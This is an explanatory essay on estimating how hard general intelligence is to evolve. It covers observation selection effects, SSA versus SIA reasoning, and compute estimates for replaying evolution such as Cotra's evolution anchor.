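# Estimating how difficult general intelligence is to produce from limited evidence

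## What one success can and cannot show about difficulty

General intelligence is the ability to reason, learn and solve problems across nearly all the domains in which humans do. Evolution on Earth is the only known process that has produced it without help from beings who already had it, and it took billions of years. Astronomers ask how hard this was to estimate the chance of finding other civilisations, and forecasters of artificial intelligence ask the same question to estimate how much work remains. Both groups have only one success to study, and they are themselves products of it.

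Two papers define intelligence slightly differently. *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (Shulman and Bostrom, 2012), a philosophical paper on what human evolution implies for machines, defines human-level AI as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance in virtually all domains of interest. *The Log Log Prior for the Frequency of Extraterrestrial Intelligences*, by the astronomer Lacki (2016), defines an intelligence as an organism biologically capable of building technology that can signal across interstellar distances. Humans are the only species on Earth that meets either definition, so the difference hardly matters for evolution. It can matter for machines, which may be far better than humans at some tasks and poor at others.

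### Three senses of difficulty

"Difficult" can refer to three quantities here, and it is easy to slide between them.

One sense of difficulty is a probability, the fraction $p$ of planets with life that go on to produce general intelligence. From here on, "difficult" means that $p$ is small, unless the text names another sense.

Another is an expected waiting time. The astrophysicists Spiegel and Turner (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of the astrobiological implications of life's early emergence on Earth*, treat the origin of life as an event with a constant chance $\lambda$ per billion years, and the same simple model works for intelligence. The average wait is $1/\lambda$, and the chance that the event happens within a habitable window of length $T$ is

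$$p = 1 - e^{-\lambda T}.$$

For a window of 5 billion years, an average wait of 10 billion years gives $p \approx 0.39$, and a wait a million times longer gives $p \approx 5 \times 10^{-7}$. When the average wait is much shorter than the window, $p$ hardly changes with it, so average waits of 50 million and 500 million years both make $p$ practically 1. Converting an average wait into $p$ also assumes that the chance per year stays constant, and Lacki gives a reason to doubt that. Life fixed its genetic code very early and has hardly been able to change it since. If intelligence happens to require a particular kind of code, a planet's prospects depend on that early accident, and extra time helps little.

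The remaining sense of difficulty is the amount of search. Shulman and Bostrom ask how much of the space of possible algorithms a process must try before it finds one that yields human-level intelligence. They cite a very rough estimate by the computer scientist Eric Baum that between $10^{30}$ and $10^{40}$ creatures have lived on Earth. That estimate covers only the planet where the search succeeded. If $p$ were $10^{-20}$, evolution would need on average $10^{20}$ planets like Earth per success, for a total of between $10^{50}$ and $10^{60}$ creatures. Using evolution to measure the amount of search therefore requires some idea of $p$.

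### One success, counted two ways

Bayesian reasoning is the usual tool for this. It starts from a prior, which describes how strongly one believes each possible value of $p$ before seeing the evidence. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if a given value of $p$ is the true one. Multiplying the two and rescaling so that the total is 1 gives the posterior, the belief one should hold afterwards:

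$$\text{posterior}(p) \propto \text{prior}(p) \times \text{likelihood}(p).$$

Suppose nobody knows $p$ even to the nearest power of ten, and the prior divides probability equally among the thirty tenfold ranges between $10^{-30}$ and 1. The probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 is then 1/30, or about 3%, the same as the probability that it lies between $10^{-30}$ and $10^{-29}$.

Lacki gives an example that makes such a wide spread less surprising. If intelligence depends on ten independent conditions, each with a probability of one half, then $p$ is 1/1,024; with a hundred conditions, it is about $10^{-30}$. So someone who cannot tell whether there are ten conditions or a hundred is already unsure of $p$ by 27 orders of magnitude.

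Now suppose an outside observer picks a planet with life at random and finds general intelligence on it. The likelihood of that finding is $p$. Multiplying it by the prior density, which is proportional to $1/p$, gives a constant, so the posterior is flat between (almost) 0 and 1. The probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 rises from 1/30 to about 0.9, and the probability that $p$ is below one in a thousand falls from 0.9 to about 0.001. Small values of $p$ become unlikely because they make the finding unlikely. If $p$ were one in a trillion, for example, a random pick would almost never find general intelligence.

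Humans did not find Earth that way, because anyone doing this calculation must be on a planet where intelligence arose. If the universe has enough planets that intelligence turns up somewhere whatever $p$ is, observers were certain to find that it arose on their own planet, whether $p$ is 0.5 or $10^{-25}$. The likelihood of that observation is 1 for every value of $p$, so the prior does not change, and the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 stays at 1/30.

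The two cases differ because of an observation selection effect, a bias that Bostrom (2002), in *Anthropic bias*, describes as evidence being filtered by the precondition that some suitably placed observer exists to have it. Ordinary selection effects work similarly. Sandberg, in *Observer selection effects*, retells the wartime case of the statistician Abraham Wald, who advised putting armour on aircraft where the returning planes had no bullet holes, because planes hit in those places had not come back. Similarly, planets where intelligence failed to arise are missing from the record because nobody is there to report on them.

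Our existence is uninformative about difficulty because observers had a large number of other chances to arise. The common explanation, that we could never have observed our own absence, is not quite right. With $N$ planets in the universe, the probability that at least one produces observers is $1-(1-p)^N$. If $N$ is 1, this equals $p$, and the observers get the full update to 0.9. Barlow (2024) derives this in *Inference by Multiple Identical Observers* and calls it somewhat remarkable, since such observers could not have seen the alternative either. He also shows that as $N$ grows without limit, the same rule leaves any prior unchanged.

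For intermediate values of $N$, Brewer, Lewis and Goodman (2026) find in *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* that our existence is evidence only against values of $p$ below about $1/N$. Lacki estimates that the observable universe has roughly $10^{21}$ rocky planets. If all of them had life and there were no others, our existence would mostly rule out the lowest nine powers of ten in the prior, and the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 would rise from 0.033 to about 0.047. In an infinite universe, even this small increase disappears.

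Shulman and Bostrom reduce the question to two hypotheses. Under Non-hard Intelligence, a smooth path of small improvements leads from the simplest nervous systems to human-level brains, and most planets with life evolve them. Under Hard Intelligence, workable designs are rare and no smooth path leads to them, so only 1 in $10^{1000}$ planets with life succeeds. (In Lacki's picture, that would take about 3,300 coin-flip conditions.) A success on a randomly picked planet would multiply the odds in favour of Non-hard Intelligence by more than $10^{999}$, but our own success leaves the odds unchanged, because every civilisation that evolves finds itself on a planet where intelligence evolved. This holds only if the universe has something like $10^{1000}$ living planets. If it had $10^{21}$, our existence would be overwhelming evidence against Hard Intelligence.

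Observation selection effects do not undermine all the evidence from evolution on Earth. Bats and dolphins evolved echolocation, and humans would presumably be here to notice whether or not they had. If one hypothesis is that echolocation exists on 1% of planets with observers like us, and another is that it exists on all of them, then finding it here multiplies the odds of the second relative to the first by 100, according to Shulman and Bostrom. Shulman's *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?* also contrasts echolocation with intelligence, arguing that the naive inference "It evolved here, so it probably isn't ridiculously hard" is sensible for echolocation but suspect for intelligence.

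### What a second case would add

Suppose that astronomers examine one more planet with life, picked without regard to whether anything intelligent lives there, and find a civilisation that arose independently. Our own case still contributes a likelihood of 1, but the new one contributes $p$. The probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 rises to 0.9, the same value the outside observer would reach after this discovery. Spiegel and Turner make the same point about the origin of life. Our existence guarantees that we find life on our own planet, but not elsewhere in the galaxy, so discovering a second origin, on Mars for example, would sharply reduce the probability that life almost never starts.

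The second case must be independent of the first. Microbes that travelled from Earth to Mars would not be evidence of how often life begins, and a colony would not be evidence of how often intelligence does. The second case must also have at least roughly the same $p$, and the calculation must include the size of the search. If astronomers checked a billion living planets and found one civilisation, the natural estimate of $p$ would be about one in a billion, and the discovery would not justify an estimate of 0.9.

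A failure would change the estimate much less. If the one extra planet turned out to have life but no intelligence, the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 would fall from 0.033 to 0.021, because this prior already gives most of the probability to values of $p$ for which that result is expected.

Earth is limited evidence both because it is a single case and because observers were bound to find a success there. A single randomly picked success would be strong evidence that intelligence is not astronomically rare, although the flat posterior would still make $p = 0.15$ as credible as $p = 0.95$. With the selection effect, Earth's success shows that $p$ is not zero and, in a large universe, very little else. Lacki writes that our being the only such species on Earth fits a probability of 0.01 about as well as one of $10^{-100}$.

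### Why the prior matters so much

Two people who began with different priors would reach similar estimates after observing thousands of planets, but a single observation would leave them mostly where they began. The table gives the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 under three priors, each arguably expressing ignorance, before any evidence and after one or two successes on randomly picked planets.

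| Prior spreads belief evenly over | No evidence | One random success | Two random successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| $p$ itself | 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.999 |
| the powers of ten of $p$, down to $10^{-30}$ | 0.033 | 0.9 | 0.99 |
| $1/p$, the average number of planets per success, up to $10^{30}$ | $9 \times 10^{-30}$ | 0.033 | 0.9 |

Moving up a row has the same effect as adding one random success. The choice of prior therefore matters as much as the most informative single observation possible. When a selection effect cancels that observation, only the first column of figures applies. Spiegel and Turner used the same three shapes of prior in their model of the origin of life. For two of them, the posterior matched the prior almost exactly, whatever the data.

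They prefer the prior over powers of ten, since it claims no knowledge even of the scale of the answer. *Fermi's paradox, extraterrestrial life and the future of humanity* (2015) also dismisses the first row, on the grounds that an even spread over $p$ is one modelling assumption among many and not a mark of objectivity. That seems right, because the first row assigns a 90% probability to intelligence being common before any evidence is considered. But the second row depends on an arbitrary lower bound, set at $10^{-30}$ in the worked example. Lowering it to $10^{-1000}$ reduces the starting probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 from 1/30 to 1/1000. One clean random success would still raise that probability to 0.9, so the choice of bound stops mattering for the outside observer, though it always matters for observers looking at their own planet.

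Lacki considers the extreme case. Physics allows a finite number of configurations of the observable universe, and if that number sets the lower limit, the prior probability that aliens exist anywhere we could see is about $10^{-122}$. No telescope observation could persuade someone with that prior, because fraud or hallucination would always be a more likely explanation. Roughly speaking, his remedy spreads belief over the order of magnitude of the number of conditions intelligence requires. This gives an 18% chance of aliens within the observable universe, or between 1.4% and 47% when he varies the other assumptions. That range is probably a fairer picture of what is known than the 18% figure.

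### The views and what divides them

Some people, including the roboticist Hans Moravec and the philosopher David Chalmers, take evolution's success as a sign that human engineers can produce intelligence too. Others answer that, because of the selection effect, our existence shows nothing by itself. A third group infers that intelligence is rare from its late appearance in Earth's habitable window, as one would expect if it required several hard steps, changes whose average waiting time is much longer than the window. Their opponents think that Earth's environment determined the timing, and that intelligence appeared as soon as conditions allowed.

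Much of the disagreement stems from how to count one's own existence as evidence. The figure of 1/30 comes from reasoning as if one were drawn at random from the observers who actually exist (the Self-Sampling Assumption). The rival Self-Indication Assumption favours hypotheses on which more observers like oneself exist, and under it our own planet warrants the full update to 0.9. The two sides also disagree about which prior to start from and how much the intelligence of crows and octopuses shows about the evolution of human-level minds. They further disagree about whether what was hard for natural selection is hard for people with computers, and whether the AI systems built so far count as a second case.

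## The argument that evolution shows intelligence is within reach

Hans Moravec (1976), then a computer vision researcher at Stanford, argued in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* that animal brains show that intelligence is possible, just as birds, bats and insects showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible long before people managed it. He thought slow computers were holding AI back, as weak engines had held back early aircraft. Samuel Langley's steam-powered aircraft had too little power for its weight. Once engines were good enough, engineers could fly mediocre aeroplanes, learn from them, and overtake birds within a few decades. Moravec estimated that the computers of his day were between a hundred thousand and a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as vision. He expected faster machines to let AI researchers learn by experiment,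 as the aeroplane builders had.

The analogy rests on a general argument about design. The effort of trying every arrangement of $n$ parts grows exponentially with $n$ for any designer. With ten options for each of 100 parts, there are $10^{100}$ arrangements. A designer who can settle the parts five at a time needs only twenty stages of $10^5$ trials, or two million trials in all. Evolution also worked in stages, from amino acids to proteins, cells, organs and animals. Moravec concluded that because evolution had limited time and material, nothing we find in nature can be impossibly difficult to design.

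The fact that evolution produced intelligence is a good reason to think that some step-by-step route to it exists. It is a weaker reason to think that engineers can find one with reasonable resources, because evolution could have found its route within its limited resources by luck.

In *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), the computer scientist John McCarthy doubted that existing ideas about AI would reach human level even with a billion times the processing power. He thought the computers of the time might get there if someone programmed them well enough. The economist Robin Hanson raised a similar objection in a later debate with Moravec (Hanson and Moravec 1998), arguing that if a lack of knowledge holds a field back, there is no particular reason for its progress to follow computing power.

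In 1976 Moravec thought that electronics could close the millionfold gap in ten years. In his essay *Robots, Re-Evolving Mind* (2000), he still put the gap at a millionfold and expected closing it to take another two or three decades. The evidence from nature was the same both times, so his dates cannot have come from it.

Center on Long-Term Risk's *Birds, Brains, Planes, and AI* defends the analogy with data from aviation. A sceptic might object that evolution needed billions of generations of billions of individuals to produce birds, so engineers should not expect to achieve flight quickly. But a forecaster who ignored this and asked only when engines would match the power-to-weight ratio of bird muscle would have predicted the date of powered flight well. Flight is a favourable example, though, because evolution also produced cells that copy themselves out of simple chemicals, and engineers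 have not yet built a machine from scratch that can do this.

### Chalmers's version

Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, reduces the argument to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution produced it, then we can produce AI before long. Chalmers uses "AI" to mean a system at least as intelligent as an average human, and "before long" to mean within centuries. He concludes that, absent defeaters, there will be AI before long. Defeaters are things that stop people from using abilities they have, such as a disaster or a decision not to build AI.

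The argument depends mostly on the second premise. Chalmers defends it by arguing that evolution produced intelligence without having any intelligence or foresight. Humans have both, so in principle they should be able to produce it much faster. He calls this a prima facie case and is cautious about dates. He put the chance of human-level AI before 2100 at somewhat over one half, and said he would be surprised to see it within three decades.

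Chalmers also notes that an opponent could resist the argument by holding that evolution had supernatural help, relied on processes that are not mechanical, needed a history too complex to duplicate, or needed an enormous amount of luck. In reply, he adds to both premises that evolution worked "mechanically and nonmiraculously", and he counts extraordinary luck as a miracle. This makes the second premise easier to accept but the first harder to establish. It is a fact of biology that humans evolved, but the first premise now also requires that they did so without extraordinary luck. That is a claim about $p$, the fraction of living planets that produce general intelligence, and the selection effect makes it doubtful that our own existence supports any such claim.

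### Two arguments with one shared premise

Shulman and Bostrom separate two arguments that are easy to run together. The argument from problem difficulty leaves open what methods engineers will use:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then human intelligence is not hard for evolutionary processes to produce.
3. If it is not hard for evolution, it is not extremely difficult for engineers.
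4. If it is not extremely difficult for engineers, they will probably do it before too long.

It follows that engineers will probably build human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms relies on copying evolution's method with a program that generates variants, tests them, and breeds new ones from the best. It keeps the first two premises and replaces the others with the claim that computers will soon be fast enough to repeat, on a human timescale, all the selection that led to us. Engineers could then evolve a human-level system without understanding how it works.

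Both arguments assume that evolution's success means the task was not hard for evolution. If $p$ is small, that success is much weaker evidence that engineers can succeed, and replaying evolution would take about $1/p$ planets on average to produce one success. The estimates below accept the assumption and cover replaying evolution on a single planet.

The argument from problem difficulty also needs a reason to believe that engineers can manage what was not hard for evolution. Shulman and Bostrom point out that optimism about programmers' ingenuity has to come from somewhere other than evolution. Someone optimistic enough does not need the evolutionary argument, because they would expect programmers to solve even problems that were extremely hard for evolution. So the argument matters most to people with moderate confidence in engineers. One can at least try to check the hardware claim in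 the other argument by calculation.

### The cost of replaying evolution

From here on, difficulty means the amount of search, measured in computation. Shulman and Bostrom assume that the insights relevant to AI lie in nervous systems, which are less than a billion years old, so they leave out the much longer period in which molecules and cells evolved. In an evolutionary algorithm, the fitness function, the test that determines which variants breed, usually takes the most computation. For intelligence, that test plausibly involves simulating how each brain develops and learns, so Shulman and Bostrom count neurons rather than animals.

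About $10^{19}$ insects are alive at any time. Giving each of them the $10^5$ neurons of a fruit fly, which is generous because many small insects have only a few thousand, makes $10^{24}$ neurons. Another factor of ten covers all other animals, for a total of $10^{25}$. (Humans before agriculture contributed fewer than $10^{18}$.) Replaying a billion years in a single year means running everything $10^9$ times faster than life. The required speed is then

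$$10^{25} \times 10^{9} \times c,$$

where $c$ is the computation needed to simulate one neuron in real time. The unit is FLOPS, floating-point operations (FLOP) per second.

| How the simulation treats a neuron | FLOPS per neuron | Speed needed (FLOPS) |
|---|---|---|
| Abstract model of whole groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | $10^{34}$ to $10^{35}$ |
| Very simple model of each neuron | $10^3$ | $10^{37}$ |
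| Realistic electrical model (Hodgkin-Huxley) | $10^6$ | $10^{40}$ |
| Detailed model with many compartments | $10^9$ to $10^{10}$ | $10^{43}$ to $10^{44}$ |

Shulman and Bostrom give a range of $10^{31}$ to $10^{44}$ FLOPS. The upper figure matches their inputs, but the lower one is a thousand times too small. To get $10^{31}$, simulating each neuron would have to use only a thousandth of an operation per second.

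The slip affects one of their conclusions, that even a century of continued Moore's law would not close the gap. They started from Japan's K computer, then the fastest in the world at $10^{16}$ FLOPS, and assumed a tenfold gain every 6.7 years. A century at that rate adds 15 orders of magnitude, which almost exactly reaches the printed lower figure. Reaching the corrected figure of $10^{34}$ would take about 120 years, so their conclusion fits that figure better.

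Shulman and Bostrom treat the range as an upper bound, because natural selection was a wasteful way to search for intelligence. Much of the selection was for other traits, such as those involved in the arms race between parasites and immune systems. Mutations that had always been lethal kept recurring. In dangerous environments, animals often died before an improved ability to learn could make up for the extra energy and slower development it required. An engineer could avoid much of this waste, and Shulman and Bostrom suggest that doing so might reduce the computation needed by 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude, though they have no good basis for choosing among these figures. Better hardware and better search would together have to provide an improvement of between 18 and 28 orders of magnitude over the K computer. They doubt that the bound can be lowered enough for the argument from evolutionary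 algorithms to succeed, which leaves the less precise argument from problem difficulty.

### The evolution anchor

A later estimate has had more influence on forecasts. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, published a long draft report on when transformative AI might arrive, meaning software with at least as profound an impact as the Industrial Revolution. She estimated how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020, using six biological quantities as reference points. The largest was the evolution anchor, the computation done by all nervous systems over evolutionary history. Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, set out the three numbers behind it:

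- the first neurons appeared about $10^{16}$ seconds ago
- about $10^{21}$ of our ancestors and their contemporaries were alive at any one time
- the average one performed about as much computation as a nematode worm, $10^4$ FLOP per second

The product is $10^{41}$ FLOP. The middle number comes mostly from worms, but including larger animals would not change the result much. For example, seven billion human brains at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second each add up to slightly less than the worms do.

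Cotra's figure is a total amount of computation, whereas Shulman and Bostrom give a speed. A computer running at $10^{34}$ FLOPS for a year performs about $3 \times 10^{41}$ FLOP, so the two estimates nearly match, even though one starts from fruit flies and the other from worms. But this holds only for the way of simulating a neuron that takes the least computation. Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron models imply a total of about $3 \times 10^{51}$ FLOP.

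The anchor works as an upper bound if human methods of designing and training AI are at least as efficient as natural selection. Cotra gave it a weight of 10% in her forecast. It deserves attention because many people have relied on her report. Ahuja and Schmidt cite a survey in which the report was the second most common source people deferred to about timelines, after their own inside view. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) lists independent validation of influential forecasting models among the things the field still lacks.

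### What the surroundings would cost

Simulated neurons need an environment to respond to, and that environment would also have to be computed. Nuño Sempere, a forecaster, argued that Cotra's estimate leaves this computation out, and he offered two reference points for its size. Hardware for the computer game Minecraft performs about $5 \times 10^{11}$ FLOP per second, and a simulation of Earth's atmosphere takes about $4 \times 10^{13}$. Ahuja and Schmidt calculated that running these for a billion years would take $5 \times 10^{27}$ and $4 \times 10^{29}$ FLOP respectively, both negligible next to $10^{41}$.

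That result is less reassuring than it looks, because it includes the computation for only one world, however many animals live in it. Minecraft's hardware requirements are for a single player. If each of the $10^{21}$ worms needed as much, the total would be $5 \times 10^{48}$ FLOP, and simulating the surroundings would take 50 million times as much computation as simulating the brains. Cotra's figure roughly holds only if simulating the world takes no more than about $10^4$ FLOP per second for each animal in it. That may be enough for a worm in mud, but it seems low for animals that hunt, hide and deceive one another, although there are far fewer of them.

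Nobody knows how detailed an environment must be for intelligence to evolve in it. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours trying to specify the simplest one that would work, and made little progress. They also noticed that the exercise undermines itself, because the evolution anchor was appealing as a measure of what had been enough to produce intelligence, and a simplified environment replaces that measurement with a guess.

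Shulman and Bostrom are less worried about this. They doubt that the best environment for evolving intelligence is the one that most closely resembles nature. An artificial one could reward abstract reasoning directly, much as AI programs already develop in simple games or in worlds of mathematical proofs. A short test of competence might also take far less computation than simulating a brain for its whole life. They accept that the simulation would be hopeless if it had to be accurate down to microscopic physics. Using robots in the real world would avoid the need to simulate an environment, but repeating important evolutionary steps could take millions of years.

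A blogger writing as Meandering Moose has estimated the computation needed for a simulation close to that extreme. The blogger starts with ten billion people with $10^{28}$ atoms each, multiplies by a million to cover other life and the environment, and assumes one operation per atom per second for $10^{16}$ seconds, which gives $10^{60}$ FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of a million is arbitrary and that one operation per atom is far too few.

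Ege Erdil found a way to avoid choosing a level of detail, by asking how much computation Earth's energy supply could have powered. Landauer's principle sets a minimum energy for erasing one bit of information, which is proportional to temperature. At 3 kelvin it is about $3 \times 10^{-23}$ joules. Earth's energy budget is about $4 \times 10^{24}$ joules a year, enough for $10^{47}$ erasures. Erdil then makes four reductions:

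- by a factor of 100, because Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin
- by 100 to 1,000, because one FLOP takes that many erasures
- by 10,000 to 100,000, because real physical systems fall far short of the limit
- by 100 to 1,000, because most of the energy has nothing to do with evolution

Together these leave between $10^{34}$ and $10^{37}$ FLOP a year. Erdil uses $10^{36}$, which gives $10^{45}$ over a billion years.

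The energy budget is known better than any other number in these estimates, but the last two reductions are rough guesses. Ahuja and Schmidt also point out that simulating a process can take more energy than the process itself. Water sloshing in a glass uses very little energy, for example, while a computer that tracked every molecule would use a great deal. So Erdil's figure may limit the information processing that nature did without limiting what a computer would need to reproduce it.

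Ahuja and Schmidt also propose their own upper bound, which uses the same principle as Erdil's but is tighter. They assume that evolution turned Earth's energy into computation no more efficiently than a human does. They report upper bounds of $2 \times 10^{40}$ FLOP using the efficiency of the whole body and $6 \times 10^{40}$ using that of the brain, both slightly below Cotra's number. But the method they describe gives a much higher bound. Earth's energy budget over a billion years is $4 \times 10^{33}$ joules, and a brain that performs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second on 20 watts gets $5 \times 10^{13}$ FLOP from each joule. Multiplying the two gives $2 \times 10^{47}$ FLOP, about three million times their brain-based figure, and they do not explain the difference. They published the work as an unpolished draft, and this part should probably carry little weight.

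| Estimate | What it counts | Total FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Ahuja and Schmidt | Earth's energy, at human efficiency | 2 to $6 \times 10^{40}$ |
| Cotra | worm-sized nervous systems | $10^{41}$ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, cheapest neuron | $10^{25}$ neurons for a billion years | $3 \times 10^{41}$ |
| Erdil | Earth's energy, with physical losses | $10^{45}$ |
| Shulman and Bostrom, most detailed neuron | $10^{25}$ neurons for a billion years | $3 \times 10^{51}$ |
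| Meandering Moose | every atom in living things and their surroundings | $10^{60}$ |

### What would make the bound fail

All six rows estimate an upper bound, the computation that would be enough if engineers could do no better than repeat evolution. The true requirement could be far lower. Marius Hobbhahn, for instance, would cut the anchor's weight from 10% to 3% because evolutionary algorithms are so inefficient, and Eliezer Yudkowsky would discard all of Cotra's anchors because he expects progress to come from new kinds of algorithm. Since the estimates are upper bounds, raising one from $10^{41}$ to $10^{45}$ increases the computation at which evolution's example guarantees success, but doesn't show that AI is harder to build.

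More seriously, even the stated amount might not be enough, for instance because the count starts too late. Shulman and Bostrom mention Eric Baum's argument that the organisation of the genome, which is older than any neuron, already embodied a valuable way of representing designs. If so, part of the search took place before the period these estimates cover.

Engineers might also be searching among designs that can't produce general intelligence, in which case no amount of computation would be enough. Jennifer Lin, another critic of Cotra's report, points out that evolution explored a wider range of brain designs than the AI methods of 2020 can express, including brains whose wiring changes over a lifetime.

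The conversion from brains to FLOP could also be wrong. Published estimates for the human brain range from $10^{12}$ to $7 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP per second, a spread of more than nine orders of magnitude. Estimates for worms and insects rest on similar reasoning. If the conversion underestimates the FLOP, correcting it would raise the bound by a large but limited amount.

Luck is the one source of error with no obvious limit. Erdil estimates that the correction for it is at most six orders of magnitude, but his figure depends on a particular model of how often civilisations arise. If Hard Intelligence were true, and only one living planet in $10^{1000}$ evolved intelligence, Cotra's method would give about $10^{1041}$ FLOP.

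## Whether our own existence counts as evidence

How much allowance to make for luck depends on $p$. Two people who agree on all the biology can still disagree enormously about $p$ if they follow different rules for treating their own existence as evidence. Hard Intelligence could well be true under one common rule but is barely worth considering under that rule's main rival.

### Two rules and a coin toss

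Shulman and Bostrom explain the rules with an example called God's Coin Toss. God tosses a fair coin and creates ten people if it lands heads, or a thousand if it lands tails. Each person is alone in a numbered room, knows the set-up, and cannot contact the others. An occupant wonders how the coin landed, and then learns that their room is one of the first ten.

The Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA) is the rule that observers should reason as if they were a random sample from all the observers in their reference class. The reference class is the set of observers one counts oneself among, here everybody in a room. Before learning the room number, an occupant has no reason to favour either result, since everybody is in the same position whichever way the coin fell. All the occupants would be in the first ten rooms after heads, but only 1% of them would be after tails. An occupant who learns that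 they are in one of those ten rooms should therefore consider heads 100 times as probable as tails.

The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that one's own existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist, other things being equal. To apply it, one multiplies the ordinary probability of each possible world by the number of observers there whose situation is indistinguishable from one's own, then rescales so that the total is 1. An occupant who doesn't know the room number could be any of a thousand people after tails but only one of ten after heads, so tails starts out 100 times as probable as heads. Once the occupant learns the room number, ten candidates remain either way, and the odds return to even.

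| Rule | Probability of heads before learning the room | Probability of heads afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | 1/2 | 100/101 |
| SIA | 1/101 | 1/2 |

The room number shifts the odds by a factor of 100 under both rules. They differ only in where the occupant starts.

If the reference class is evolved intelligent beings, SSA formalizes the claim that our existence alone is not evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. Every member of the class comes from a planet where intelligence evolved, so in a large universe the probability that $p$ exceeds 0.1 stays at 1/30.

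Under SIA, the number of planets with observers like us matters. Non-hard Intelligence predicts about $10^{1000}$ times as many of these planets as Hard Intelligence does, so its odds rise by that factor. According to Shulman and Bostrom, even if all the other evidence made Hard Intelligence a trillion trillion times as probable as Non-hard Intelligence, someone who accepted SIA should still happily bet ten billion dollars against a cent that Hard Intelligence is false. SIA would therefore support the premise behind both evolutionary arguments for AI, but it would do so by justifying a very confident claim about biology with almost no biological evidence.

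### How far SIA can push

Despite the factor of $10^{1000}$, SIA does not favour the highest possible $p$, because it counts only observers who see what we see, including that intelligence took about 4.5 billion years to appear. In a simple model where intelligence has a constant chance $\lambda$ of appearing per billion years, the number of planets on which it appears at time $t$ is proportional to $\lambda e^{-\lambda t}$. For $t$ = 4.5 billion years, this is largest when the average wait is also 4.5 billion years. An average wait of 450 million years would produce more civilisations in total, but only about 1/800 as many that arrived as late as ours. With a habitable window of 5 billion years, the favoured wait gives $p \approx 0.67$. Shulman and Bostrom likewise suggest that SIA might favour an intermediate difficulty, where intelligence arises fairly reliably but usually takes several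 billion years.

We also see no aliens. If civilisations were common and some of them spread between the stars, one might have colonised Earth before humans evolved. Neal (2006), in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning*, models this trade-off, and a simplified version of his model shows its effect. Let $K$ be the number of civilisations that would have reached us or shown themselves by now if every living planet had produced one. The expected number is then $Kp$, and the chance that none did so is about $e^{-Kp}$. Multiplying by SIA's preference for more observers gives

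$$\text{likelihood}(p) \propto p\,e^{-Kp},$$

which is largest at $p = 1/K$. If $K$ is a million, the prior over powers of ten leads to a probability of roughly 85% that $p$ lies between one in ten million and three in a million. Intelligence would be rare by most standards, though nowhere near as rare as under Hard Intelligence.

But nobody knows $K$, and SIA favours small values of it. If interstellar travel is practically impossible, or civilisations nearly always destroy themselves first, then $K$ is small and the galaxy can hold many observers who see an empty sky. Shulman and Bostrom note that even a starting probability of 0.1% for such an explanation would be enough for SIA to favour it. In the simplified model, its odds against the alternative that $K$ is a million would rise to about a thousand to one. They also cite an argument by the philosopher Katja Grace that complicates the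 use of SIA to defend AI. Advanced AI should be better than we are at overcoming barriers to interstellar travel, so SIA and an empty sky together should lower our confidence that such powerful AI is possible.

The simulation hypothesis, that we are computer simulations run by some advanced civilisation, further complicates the count of observers. If simulated brains can be conscious, simulated observers with our experiences could vastly outnumber biological ones. SIA would turn even a small initial belief in this hypothesis into near certainty. The number of observers like us would then depend mostly on how much of the universe's matter had been turned into computers. Once intelligence is common enough for civilisations to have claimed a large share of that matter, making intelligence more common adds few observers. SIA is therefore compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude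 rarer than once per solar system, but it still makes the probability of Hard Intelligence negligible.

Under SIA, anyone who gives some positive probability to a world with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that such a world exists. Both hypotheses can produce infinitely many observers in that world, so counting them no longer favours either hypothesis without a further rule for comparing infinite populations.

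### The presumptuous philosopher

Bostrom's main objection to SIA concerns two cosmological theories that ordinary evidence supports equally. In Neal's version, one theory predicts about ten trillion intelligent species in the universe and the other predicts about ten. A philosopher who accepts SIA concludes, without doing any experiments, that the first theory is a trillion times more probable. If experiments later seem to refute that theory, the philosopher will decide that the experiments went wrong, since fraud, incompetence and bad luck are all far more common than one in a trillion. The case for Non-hard Intelligence has the same form, with an even larger factor.

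One defence of SIA is that people who reject it are just as presumptuous, but at a different moment. The usual example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and wake her on Monday. If a fair coin lands tails, they give her a drug that erases her memory of Monday and wake her again on Tuesday. If she reasons as SIA does, she should believe on waking that the probability of heads is 1/3, whereas SSA alone gives 1/2. Neal finds the arguments for 1/3 conclusive. In one of them, Beauty is offered a bet every time she wakes, and she wins two dollars if the coin landed tails and loses three if it landed heads. If she believes the probability is 1/2, she turns the bet down, but accepting it every time would earn her an average of 50 cents per experiment.

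Now suppose that tails leads to a million wakings. Under SIA, Beauty wakes up almost certain of tails. Under SSA, she wakes up undecided, but if someone tells her that this is the first waking, she becomes almost certain that a fair coin landed heads. The blog post *the unpresumptuous philosopher* argues that these two positions are equally unintuitive, so ridiculous certainty is not an objection to SIA alone. Neal compares humans with bacteria, which are about $10^{21}$ times as numerous on Earth. Under SSA with all intelligent beings as the reference class, merely noticing that one is not a bacterium cuts the odds that bacteria are intelligent by a factor of $10^{21}$. Under SIA, the greater number of observers there would be if bacteria were intelligent exactly cancels that reduction.

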